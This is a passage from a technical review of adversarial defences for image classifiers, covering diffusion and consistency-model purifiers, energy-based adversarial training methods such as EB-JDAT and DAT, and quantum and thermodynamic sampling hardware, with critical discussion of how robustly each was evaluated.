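x(t') = √α(t') · x̂ + √(1 − α(t')) · z

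With five steps in both the defence and the attack, robust accuracy rose steadily as the share of new noise increased. DiffAP also applies guidance at every second step, pulling the estimated clean image towards the received one. Zhang and colleagues claim that it is more than 20 points more robust than earlier purifiers and samples ten times as fast. If that speed were relative to DiffPure's ten seconds, one image would take about a second.

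This gain may be overstated for two reasons. First, new noise makes each gradient less reliable, so an attack that averages too few draws will look weaker than it should, as happened with DiffPure. Second, attacks have exploited the guidance in both GDMP and MimicDiffusion. Zhang and colleagues argue that Lee and Kim misjudged guidance because guided and unguided purifiers perform differently across settings. A better test would use exact gradients through the guidance and many more noise draws.

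### A single network pass

Estimating the clean image directly in one step is fastest, but the result is an average of many possible originals, so it looks blurred when the image is very noisy.

A consistency model avoids this blur. When a diffusion model denoises without adding fresh noise, each noisy image follows a path to one clean image. The consistency model f learns to return that clean image from any point on the path. At each training step, the diffusion model moves a noisy image one step along the path, and training adjusts f so that its outputs before and after the step agree. At t = 0, f must return its input unchanged, so agreement between neighbouring points carries the correct output from low noise levels to high ones. This is a form of distillation, which means training a fast network to reproduce the results of a slow one.

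Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, applied distillation to Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Their purifier, One Step Control Purification (OSCP), compresses the image with an encoder, adds noise to the compressed version, removes the noise with one pass through the diffusion network, and rebuilds the picture with a decoder. A simple edge detector also traces the outlines in the received image, and another network uses them to keep the result close to the original.

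Lei and colleagues added attacks to the training. At each update, PGD searches for a change to the compressed image that fools a ResNet-50 classifier, and the purifier learns to remove that change together with the Gaussian noise. OSCP is therefore less independent of particular attacks than purification is supposed to be.

Lei and colleagues report that OSCP purified one ImageNet picture in about 0.1 seconds on a card they call the NVIDIA F40, compared with about 9 seconds for GDMP and 11 for DiffPure. This time does not depend on how much noise they add. Face photographs at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels took about 0.5 seconds. They suggest using OSCP for video and self-driving cars, but at 0.1 seconds per picture, one card could purify only about every third frame of video running at 30 frames per second.

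The main robustness result is 74.2% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 under AutoAttack, with 77.6% natural accuracy. It almost certainly comes from attacks on the classifier alone. The same table gives DiffPure 73.0%, but Nie and colleagues measured 40.9% for DiffPure with the same type of classifier and the same ε when AutoAttack took the purifier into account. They measured 67.0% under an attack that ignored the purifier.

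Almost any change to the image helps against such an easy attack. In a test on 500 images, an ordinary consistency model without the attack training or the outlines scored 72.4%. The complete system scored 75.0%, and part of that difference could be chance.

Lei and colleagues also ran an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with ten steps at ε = 8/255:

| Classifier | DiffPure | OSCP |
|---|---|---|
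| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 49.4% | 56.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.6% | 34.1% |
| Swin-B | 45.1% | 53.9% |

OSCP did better with every classifier, but the attack was weak. It left DiffPure with 53.8% accuracy on ResNet-50, although Lee and Kim had reduced that to 38.7% with half the perturbation size. The attack also did not average over noise, even though OSCP adds random noise to the compressed image before passing it to the network. Lei and colleagues considered averaging unnecessary because the network itself is deterministic.

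Results for another fast purifier give further reason for caution. DISCO, a denoiser that predicts clean pixel colours without running a diffusion process, had 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA but 0.0% when Lee and Kim attacked it using direct gradients.

OSCP should be much easier to test properly than DiffPure, because the attacker differentiates through only one pass of the diffusion network. An attack with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step needs 4,000 purification runs. Run sequentially, the forward passes alone would take about seven minutes per image for OSCP and 12 hours for DiffPure.

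## Energy-trained classifiers that need no sampling at prediction

Even a purifier with a single denoising step runs a large network before the classifier, which delays each prediction. A defender can avoid this delay by using the energy only during training, so that the finished classifier labels an image in one forward pass. Two methods from 2025, EB-JDAT and DAT, work this way. Both papers report classifiers that can also generate images and are about as robust as adversarially trained ones, or more robust. In the papers' own tests, the energy terms mainly improved the generated images and added little or no robustness.

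### How adversarial training resembles energy training

Grathwohl and colleagues noticed the resemblance when they built JEM. Adversarial training and EBM training both follow a gradient to find an input that strongly activates some part of the network, then change the weights to weaken that response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, worked out how far the resemblance goes. (Neither Wang worked on DiffHammer.)

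They started with the search for an input. With JEM's energies, the classification loss is E(x, y) − E(x). Leaving out the sign function and the clipping, a PGD step is therefore

x' = x − α∇E(x) + α∇E(x, y)

and a Langevin step with the same step size is

x' = x − α∇E(x) + √(2α) · z

PGD and Langevin sampling both move the image towards lower E(x). PGD also pushes it away from the true label, while Langevin sampling adds noise. PGD starts from a real photograph and stays within ε of it, whereas a JEM chain can start from noise and move any distance. Wang and colleagues therefore call PGD a biased sampler.

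The weight update has a closer match. Let x̂ be a negative sample, meaning an input whose energy training should raise. For a real image x with label y, maximum likelihood moves the weights along

∇f(x)[y] − Σ p(k|x̂) ∇f(x̂)[k]

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and the sum runs over all classes k. Adding and subtracting ∇f(x̂)[y] splits this into two brackets:

( ∇f(x)[y] − ∇f(x̂)[y] ) + ( ∇f(x̂)[y] − Σ p(k|x̂) ∇f(x̂)[k] )

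The right-hand bracket is the gradient of log p(y|x̂). If x̂ is the attacked version of x, this gradient is exactly the update that adversarial training makes.

However, adversarial training leaves out the left-hand bracket, which can be large. Suppose an attacked cat photograph has logits of 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, so the class probabilities are 24.5%, 66.5% and 9.0%. Adversarial training raises the cat logit with weight 0.755 and lowers the dog and truck logits with weights 0.665 and 0.090. Maximum likelihood lowers all three, with weight 0.245 for cat and the same weights as before for dog and truck. The cat logit moves in opposite directions because adversarial training uses the attacked image as an example of a cat, while EBM training uses it as an example of what the model should not produce.

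Wang and colleagues connect the missing bracket to TRADES, which trains a classifier to give similar predictions for an image and its attacked version. The connection is loose, because following the bracket would push the two cat logits further apart, whereas TRADES brings the predictions together.

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* had measured the same disagreement a year earlier. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, attacks raised the joint energy E(x, y) and the weight updates lowered it. EBM training does the reverse: it finds low-energy samples and raises their energy. Both methods can leave the energy flat and low around real photographs.

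The energy of the image alone, E(x), rose after some updates and fell after others. The cat example suggests why. If the logits could move independently, the adversarial training update would raise the attacked image's energy, E(x̂), when the classifier takes the image for a dog, and lower it when the attack fails and cat still has the highest logit.

### What the link explains

The resemblance helps explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images. To generate one, a user picks a class, starts from noise and follows the gradient that makes the class more likely. With an ordinary classifier, this produces meaningless patterns. Wang and colleagues show that ordinary training amounts to using the real photographs as negative samples, so it never corrects the energy for any other input.

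An experiment in the 2021 paper supports this explanation. Ordinary classifiers were trained on images with random noise of standard deviation 8/255, 16/255 or 24/255, and only the strongest noise produced a classifier that could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships. Random noise also produces inputs with high joint energy, but far less efficiently than an attack does.

The same paper uses this idea in a training method called Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT). JEAT generates adversarial images by raising E(x, y) alone and trains the classifier to make both the image and its label probable. It still runs Langevin chains during training to supply negative samples. On CIFAR-10, JEAT had 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 30.6% under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. JEM had 6.1% under the same attack, while plain adversarial training reaches well over 40%.

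### Giving some training images more weight

Adversarial training normally weights every image equally. After finding that untargeted attacks lower a classifier's energy, Mirza and colleagues proposed Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), in which each image's weight depends on its energy. The energy comes from logits that training already computes, so calculating the weights should add almost no time.

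One aim is to reduce robust overfitting, in which a classifier keeps getting more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Mirza and colleagues found that when this happens, the energies of normal and attacked images diverge.

They reported that WEAT matched the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and exceeded it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. But *Your Classifier Can Do More*, the paper that introduced EB-JDAT, lists WEAT with 49.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and nine other adversarial training methods with 50% to 56%. The methods may not all have used the same network. On a small version of ImageNet, WEAT had 24.5% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary adversarial training method in the comparison had 21.8%. WEAT's natural accuracy was also 11 points higher.

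*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) later added an energy penalty called DER. The paper reported that DER reduced both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when training uses a fast one-step attack. These results suggest that energy is useful for monitoring and stabilising adversarial training, which WEAT and DER adjust but do not replace.

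### How AutoAttack scores a classifier

The EB-JDAT and DAT papers test their classifiers with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein also ran on JEM. A classifier must withstand all four of AutoAttack's attacks on an image. The settings are fixed, so a developer cannot accidentally weaken the test by choosing a poor step size. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, one using the ordinary classification loss and the other a loss based on ratios of logits.

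The ratio loss is there because a very confident classifier can make the ordinary one useless. For a correctly classified image, the ratio is

(highest wrong logit − true logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the true label is cat and the logits are 2 for cat and 1 and 0 for the other classes, the ratio is −0.5 and the ordinary loss is 0.41. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the ordinary loss practically zero, so its gradient vanishes, but the ratio is still −0.5.

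AutoAttack suits these classifiers much better than it suits a purifier, because they have no chain to differentiate and no noise to average over.

### EB-JDAT: bringing three kinds of energy together

*Your Classifier Can Do More* began by comparing the energies of real, attacked and generated images. Real images had similar energies to attacked images in adversarially trained classifiers, and to generated images in JEM and its successors. The paper's method, Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training (EB-JDAT), tries to give all three kinds of image similar energies.

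The average energy gap between a real image and its attacked version was 10.2 for an ordinary classifier, 5.9 for JEM, 1.5 for plain adversarial training and 0.9 for EB-JDAT. Robust accuracy rose in the same order. This does not prove that closing the gap makes a classifier robust, because any classifier whose logits barely change under attack will have both a small gap and high robustness.

EB-JDAT's objective models a real image x, its attacked version x̃ and the label y together:

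log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y|x̃, x) + log p(x̃|x) + log p(x)

EB-JDAT uses ordinary adversarial training for the label term and Langevin chains for log p(x), as in JEM, with the faster procedures of JEM++ or SADA-JEM. For the middle term, which is new, the trainer takes five steps from the real image to raise its energy, within ε = 8/255, and then updates the weights to shrink the difference between the energies of the real and attacked images. This lowers the energy of the attacked image, whereas EBM training raises the energy of its negative samples. The middle term therefore works more like a penalty on changes in energy than a normal probability model.

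The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing features of generated and real images. Lower is better.

| Method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 38.4 |
| JEM++ | 93.7% | 41.1% | 37.1 |
| SADA-JEM | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 28.4% | 38.2 |
| WEAT | 83.4% | 49.0% | 30.7 |
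| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |
| EB-JDAT with SADA-JEM | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 |

EB-JDAT did better on both measures than the best of the nine adversarial training methods, which had 87.7% natural and 55.5% robust accuracy. The paper's introduction gives 68.8% for AutoAttack, but its results list that figure under 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT had 68.4% natural and 35.6% robust accuracy, compared with 61.5% and 30.9% for the most robust alternative. On 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, it had 63.0% natural and 32.4% robust accuracy.

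EB-JDAT with JEM++ lost only 0.1 points when the attack changed from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack, while eight of the nine other methods lost between two and eight points. The network may be robust enough that AutoAttack finds few adversarial examples that PGD missed, but AutoAttack's stronger attacks may also have worked poorly on this network, so the result needs an independent test.

Training EB-JDAT on one RTX 3090 graphics card took 32 hours with JEM++ and 67 hours with SADA-JEM. The paper compares this with an estimated 1,438 hours for adversarial training on a million generated images, which reached a similar robust accuracy of 63.4%. That estimate assumes 400 passes through the million images. At the same speed per image, 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 18 hours, so EB-JDAT takes roughly two to four times as long as plain adversarial training.

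### DAT: replacing Langevin chains with an attack

EB-JDAT keeps JEM's Langevin chains in training. Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, removes them. (Xuwang Yin had also worked on the per-class detectors of 2019, which learned from attacked images in a similar way.)

DAT makes each negative sample from an unrelated image. For CIFAR-10, it picks a random class, such as cat, and takes up to 40 gradient steps that lower the joint energy of the image and that label. These steps add no noise and have no size limit. The classifier then classifies the resulting image as a cat with high confidence, whether or not it looks like one.

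The energy part of the loss then trains the network to tell real photographs from these samples:

L = −log σ(−E(x)) − log(1 − σ(−E(x̂)))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In JEM, real images and samples always pull on the energy with full weight, so energies can run off to extreme values. In DAT, the pull weakens as the network gets better at telling them apart. A photograph with an energy of −2.41 has a weight of 0.08, because its energy is already low. A sample with an energy of −3.76 has a weight of 0.98, so training pushes its energy up hard. If that energy reaches +3, the weight falls to 0.05. Yin and colleagues repeated the training five times in each of three settings, and no run diverged.

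The drawback of this stability is that the network learns which images are realistic but not how common they are. In theory, the best solution gives every realistic image an energy of exactly zero. The energy would then have no slope between realistic images, so it could not guide a purifier there.

The full loss adds ordinary adversarial training on the class labels. Yin and colleagues start from a classifier that has already been adversarially trained, then train it briefly on the full loss. The first stage can use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, but they had to freeze it in the second stage because it made the energy training unstable.

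They estimated the extra computation by counting a forward pass or an input gradient as one unit and a weight gradient as two. Plain adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 23 units per image, compared with three for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the second stage takes 109 units per image but makes only 26 passes through the data, compared with 300 in the first stage. Together, the two stages take 1.41 times as much computation as plain adversarial training.

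The attacks in the next table can change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 3.0 on ImageNet, so the results are not comparable with EB-JDAT's. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Training | Natural | Robust | FID | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 | 1.41 |
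| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.7 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 | 1.05 |

DAT generated much better images than plain adversarial training and was about equally robust on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its natural accuracy was six points lower on CIFAR-100 and almost four points lower on ImageNet. Taking more steps to make the negative samples improved the images further but lowered both natural and robust accuracy. With a larger ImageNet network, the FID fell to 3.3, about the same as for VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator.

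### Whether the energy adds robustness

Both papers trained versions without the energy terms, which is the most direct test of what those terms contribute. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with the attack's changes to the image limited per pixel for EB-JDAT and by Euclidean distance for DAT.

| Training | Natural | Robust | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-JDAT, label term only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
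| EB-JDAT, label and middle terms | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| EB-JDAT, all terms | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |
| DAT, label term only | 92.3% | 75.7% | 33.0 |
| DAT, with energy loss | 92.7% | 75.9% | 15.4 |
| DAT, with energy loss and milder image alterations | 91.9% | 75.7% | 9.1 |

In DAT, the energy loss made no meaningful difference to robustness but more than halved the FID. For the last row, Yin and colleagues only cropped and mirrored the images for the energy loss, instead of altering them as heavily as the images for the label term. The generated images improved again. Giving the energy loss more weight lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.1%.

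In EB-JDAT, the middle term added 1.7 points of robust accuracy, and the Langevin chains added nothing further. Part of that gain may come from steadier training, because the version with only the label term broke down at epoch 41 of 100. That version already had 63.0% robust accuracy, over seven points more than any of the nine adversarial training methods in the main comparison in *Your Classifier Can Do More*. Most of EB-JDAT's lead therefore comes from something other than its energy terms, perhaps details of the JEM++ training procedure. The paper calls the label-only version standard adversarial training and does not explain its high score.

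Adversarial training seems to help generation more than the reverse. A robust classifier's logits cannot change steeply with small changes to the pixels, which also keeps the energy smooth. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary instead of adversarial training for the label part of DAT, the gradients with respect to the pixels grew by orders of magnitude. The earlier *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reported that adding adversarial training to a joint energy model made training more stable and improved its images. Yin and colleagues, however, list the resulting model's FID as 41.2, slightly worse than JEM's 38.4.

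FID figures from different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how the images are generated. WEAT's FID was 30.7 with its own starting images and 177.9 with the starting images that *Your Classifier Can Do More* used for every method. The fall in FID from 173.5 to 39.7 in EB-JDAT may therefore exaggerate how much the network learned from the energy terms.

DAT's energy was not better at detecting unfamiliar images either. It scored a random CIFAR-10 photograph as more familiar than a random house number 80% of the time. The highest class probability did so 96% of the time, the same as for plain adversarial training.

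### What a defender gives up

A purifier can go in front of a classifier that someone else trained, but EB-JDAT and DAT have to change the classifier's weights. DAT's second stage takes only 2.4 hours on four AMD MI210 accelerators for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But it starts from an adversarially trained classifier, so the owner of an ordinary one would have to run adversarial training first.

These methods also train against one chosen kind of attack. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with the larger ImageNet network. They started from a classifier trained against per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, then ran the second stage with either per-pixel or Euclidean attacks.

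| Second stage | Natural | Robust, per-pixel 4/255 | Robust, Euclidean 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 59.4% | 33.4% |
| DAT, per-pixel attacks | 76.6% | 57.9% | 33.4% |
| DAT, Euclidean attacks | 75.7% | 51.9% | 56.4% |

The rise from 33.4% to 56.4% with DAT appears only when the second stage trains against Euclidean attacks. When it trained against per-pixel attacks, the energy loss did not improve Euclidean robustness and lowered per-pixel robustness by 1.5 points. A defender who expects both kinds of attack would have to train against both, even with an energy learned from real images.

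## The effect of a larger sampling budget, and hardware built to sample

DAT removed sampling chains from training, but Crum and colleagues trained their energy model with more Langevin steps, which made the purifier more robust. They took this as a reason to build quantum computers that sample faster, although they ran their experiment on ordinary computers. Several companies are designing chips that use electrical noise to sample. The only adversarial defence run with either kind of hardware appears to be a small one from 2020, which used a quantum machine to help train a classifier for 49-pixel images of digits.

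### More Langevin steps in training

Crum and colleagues first posted their paper in 2023 as *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Security* and revised it in 2025 as *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*. They trained several EBMs from persistent banks of samples and gave each EBM a different number of Langevin steps. Each finished model then purified images for a separately trained classifier, as in the 2020 defence. Hill and colleagues had varied the number of steps at prediction, but Crum and colleagues varied it in training, where extra steps add no delay to a prediction.

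Longer chains should help training because they produce better negative samples. In the toy example, where the correct loss gradient is −2, a chain started at the data gives an estimate of −0.16 after one step, −1.62 after 20 steps and −1.93 after 40. The second 20 steps therefore improve the estimate much less than the first 20.

Accuracy rose with the training budget, both on unaltered images and under attack. Crum and colleagues judged by eye that the error under attack fell exponentially with the number of steps, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm. An exponential fall means diminishing returns. If every 50 extra steps removed a tenth of the remaining errors, an error rate of 50% would fall to 45%, then 40.5%, then 36.5%. The error under attack also can't fall below the error on unaltered images.

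The strongest attack, which combined BPDA and EOT against the purifier and classifier together, still lowered accuracy considerably at every budget. But an attack using exact gradients lowered the accuracy of the smooth version of the 2020 purifier by 44 points more than BPDA did, so some of the gain from longer training could hold only against BPDA. The rise in accuracy on unaltered images does not depend on any attack, so it is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

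A second doubt is that the models with longer chains also used more computation, so the experiment does not show whether using the same computation for more weight updates would have helped as much. Hill and colleagues had found that a learning rate that never falls can ruin a model's long chains, so the number of steps is not the only factor.

### Calibration

Crum and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence here means the highest class probability. If a classifier is 80% confident about each of 100 images, it should label about 80 of them correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts images into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

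ECE = Σ (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If 60% of images fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 40% fall in a bin with 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

They computed the ECE on attacked images after purification, for PGD attacks of several strengths, and found that it fell slowly but steadily as the training budget grew. A lower ECE would help a defender who sends uncertain cases to a person, because an overconfident classifier flags too few of them. However, the fall is not a separate benefit if it came only from higher accuracy. If a classifier's confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy under attack rises from 40% to 50%, its ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.45, but its confidence is no better at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones.

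### From more sampling to quantum sampling

Crum and colleagues argue that a quantum computer capable of Gibbs sampling (drawing samples from a density proportional to exp(−E)) would produce more robust models. They propose robustness and calibration as measures of how useful such a machine is. They add that the machine would not need a costly quantum memory to hold the training images.

The experiment supports only the first part of this argument, that more sampling in training helps. It used Langevin chains in place of a quantum sampler and did not test for a quantum speed-up. Whether such a speed-up is possible depends on the algorithm.

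Motamedi and Ronagh (2024), in *Gibbs Sampling of Continuous Potentials on a Quantum Computer*, describe a quantum algorithm that is a candidate for this kind of sampling. Ronagh also worked on the robustness experiment. The algorithm solves the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a whole distribution of Langevin chains, each moving one image at a time, spreads out and settles. An ordinary computer cannot do this on a grid of images, because with nine levels for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the grid has about 10^2,931 points. A quantum computer could represent the grid with 12,288 quantum bits, or qubits, four per pixel value, because a quantum state can cover every point at once. Measuring that state gives one sample.

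The next table compares how the number of energy evaluations grows. Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest energy, d is the number of pixel values and η is the allowed error. For an energy with a single valley, κ is the ratio of its steepest to its gentlest curvature. The formulas leave out logarithms and some factors that describe the energy's shape.

| Energy | Task | Ordinary algorithm | Quantum algorithm |
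|---|---|---|---|
| Many valleys | One sample | e^Δ | e^Δ · d⁷ |
| Many valleys | An average | e^Δ / η² | e^Δ · d⁷ / η |
| Morse, with one lowest point | One sample | d³ / η² | e^(Δ/2) · d⁷ |
| A single valley | One sample | κ · d | √κ · d |

The first two rows are closest to image models, which need separate low-energy regions for cats and trucks. The quantum algorithm does not speed up drawing a single sample, and Motamedi and Ronagh say their method does not avoid the long time a chain takes to settle. The algorithm gives a quadratic gain for averages, because it needs 1/η evaluations where an ordinary one needs 1/η².

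Training needs averages, but only rough ones. A batch of 100 samples gives an average accurate to about 10%, where the quadratic gain is at most a factor of ten. One batch of ordinary samples also serves every weight in the network, whereas the formula covers one average at a time. The d⁷ factor is far larger than this gain, at about 3 × 10^24 for a CIFAR-10 image. These are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, so they do not predict running times, but they give no reason to expect a speed-up for images of this size. Motamedi and Ronagh note that many models sample in a compressed space with far fewer dimensions, but even with 64 dimensions, d⁷ would be about 4 trillion.

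The third row applies to Morse functions, which are smooth functions whose flat points are all clean peaks, valleys or saddles. For these functions, the quantum algorithm gains exponentially in precision, but a purifier has little use for that much precision. The last row comes from earlier work by Childs and colleagues. It applies only to functions with one valley, so it is a poor fit for images of different classes.

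Motamedi and Ronagh also assume that the energy is periodic, as if a pixel brighter than white became black. They suggest meeting this condition by representing each pixel value as an angle. The energy must also be very smooth, which rules out the sharp-edged network in the 2020 purifier.

The quantum algorithm is also poorly suited to purification. It starts from a uniform distribution and runs until it reaches the model's distribution, so its sample is unrelated to the image the defender received. A Langevin purifier keeps its sample related to that image by stopping its chain early. Fast Gibbs sampling could therefore improve training without making prediction faster.

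Running the algorithm would also require a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that corrects its own errors throughout a long calculation. Crum and colleagues had no such machine, so they used ordinary Langevin chains.

### A defence trained on a quantum annealer

A quantum annealer is a more limited device that physically settles into low-energy arrangements of its qubits. It cannot run Motamedi and Ronagh's algorithm, but Kehoe, Wittek and colleagues used one, the D-Wave 2000Q, to train a classifier in *Defence against adversarial attacks using classical and quantum-enhanced Boltzmann machines* (2020).

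Their model is a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of EBM with visible units for the image and label, and hidden units that capture patterns among them. Its energy is

E(x, h) = −Σ bᵢxᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ wᵢⱼxᵢhⱼ

where x holds the visible units, h the hidden ones, and b, c and w are the weights. Every hidden unit is either 0 or 1, which lets the hidden units be summed out with a short formula. Like IGEBM, the model picks the label with the lowest energy, but it does so without any sampling.

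Kehoe and colleagues first trained the model with ordinary sampling for 100 passes through the data, then replaced the chains with the annealer, taking 500 samples at a time at 20 microseconds each. They had to shrink the handwritten MNIST digits to 7 × 7 black-and-white pixels to fit the hardware. Each qubit connects to at most six others, so even a model with 16 visible and 16 hidden units needs four linked qubits per unit.

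| Attack | Best other defence | Ordinary sampling | Annealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 28.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Smallest change (DeepFool) | 26.6% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 77.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

The annealer's model was nearly three points worse under two attacks and 0.7 points better under the third, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kehoe and colleagues call the two comparable and make no strong claim of a quantum advantage.

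The annealer model's large lead over the other defences is also doubtful, because the model was not attacked directly. The attacks on the other defences had full access to the network, but a white-box attack on this one would have needed too many calls to the annealer. Anyone testing a defence on rare hardware would face the same obstacle.

### Thermodynamic chips and their energy claims

Thermodynamic chips use the random noise in their circuits to sample from an energy function. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes one such chip, which takes the parameters of a distribution from the user and returns samples. Its basic element is the pbit, a circuit that flips randomly between 0 and 1 with a programmable probability.

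Extropic announced a chip called Z1 in *From One to One Billion* (2026). Extropic says the chip has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours, with a sampling rate above 50 MHz and a power draw below one watt. The chip has only reached tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, and Extropic plans early access in 2027.

Extropic claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of graphics processors "for the right workloads". In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) make the company's case for such savings from an analysis of the whole system. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that the results are for a simple image-generation task and come from simulations and one tested random-number circuit.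 Extropic has shipped a desktop system with an earlier chip, but it offers only a small number of pbits for experiments.

Other estimates are larger but less closely based on actual hardware. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a theoretical saving of a factor of about ten million for running a diffusion model.

Measured energy savings are much smaller than 10,000-fold. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) compares how long a working machine and a graphics processor take to find a state at a target energy. With a million p-bits, the machine was 17 to 25 times as fast and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy, excluding the fixed overhead of each run. An earlier machine, on a problem a twentieth of the size, was 73 times as fast and used under 2% of the energy. These tests searched for low-energy states and involved no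 images, and the paper cautions that they do not show the limits of a dedicated chip.

The company Normal Computing has a chip called CN101 for linear algebra and random sampling. It plans a successor for high-resolution diffusion models in 2026 and a third chip for video models in late 2027 or early 2028. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, also describes CN101.

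### Could such a chip run a purifier?

A CIFAR-10 image would fit on one Z1 chip, since its 24,576 bits would take up less than a tenth of the pbits. An ImageNet image at 224 × 224 pixels would need about 1.2 million pbits, or five chips. If one Langevin step took a single cycle at 50 MHz, 1,500 steps would take 30 microseconds.

The energy function is the harder part, because Z1 samples from an Ising model, whose energy is a sum of terms for single pbits and connected pairs. The purifiers' energies come from deep networks that combine all the pixels in far more complicated ways. Extropic is developing a compiler that approximates programs such as these networks with many small energy models, but the approximation could lose the details that make purification work. Also, one pbit update is not equivalent to one Langevin step on a deep network.

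*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes running the neural network on a graphics processor and the random sampling on a probabilistic computer, with the image passing between them at each step. This keeps the full network but would do little to speed up a Langevin purifier, which spends most of its time computing the energy gradient. If the network took 95% of each step, making the random part instantaneous would speed up the step by only about 5%.

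Hardware with continuous values would suit Langevin sampling better than pbits. In *Generative thermodynamic computing*, Whitelam (2025) modelled, but did not build, a computer whose own physical motion follows Langevin dynamics, so that it would remove noise without a separate neural network. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (October 2026) claims the first working sampler with continuous values.

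No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial defence on a thermodynamic chip. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* studies a closely related subject, the robustness of energy models designed for physical hardware. Its starting hypothesis is that these models' feedback connections make them naturally robust.

Testing a purifier on such a chip would require careful attacks. A pbit that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative, so PGD through the chip would fail whether or not the defence was sound. An attacker could instead use BPDA, running the chip for the forward pass and taking gradients from a smooth simulation of it for the backward pass. Faster sampling would also speed up this attack.

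## Robustness gained for the latency paid

No sampling chip can run a purifier yet, so a defender has to decide whether purifiers are worth the delay on ordinary hardware. On the standard tests, the best adversarially trained classifiers are more robust than any purifier tested against a strong attack.

### The best classifiers without sampling

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers. All were tested at ε = 8/255, and the newest is from 2024. The most robust has 93.6% natural accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The 98 classifiers average 53.4% robust accuracy, close to the 54.9% first reported for the 1,500-step purifier.

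The leader is a version of WRN-94-16, a network with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different classifier first, by Bartoldson and colleagues, but it has the same architecture and so about the same speed. Most of the purifiers protected a WRN-28-10, which has about 36.5 million weights. The size of these networks grows with the depth (leaving out four layers) and with the square of the width, so WRN-94-16 is larger by a factor of

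(90 / 24) × (16 / 10)² = 9.6

The larger model has about 350 million weights, and one prediction takes about as much computation as 9.6 passes through the smaller network. ADP, the ten-step purifier, takes as long as 176 passes.

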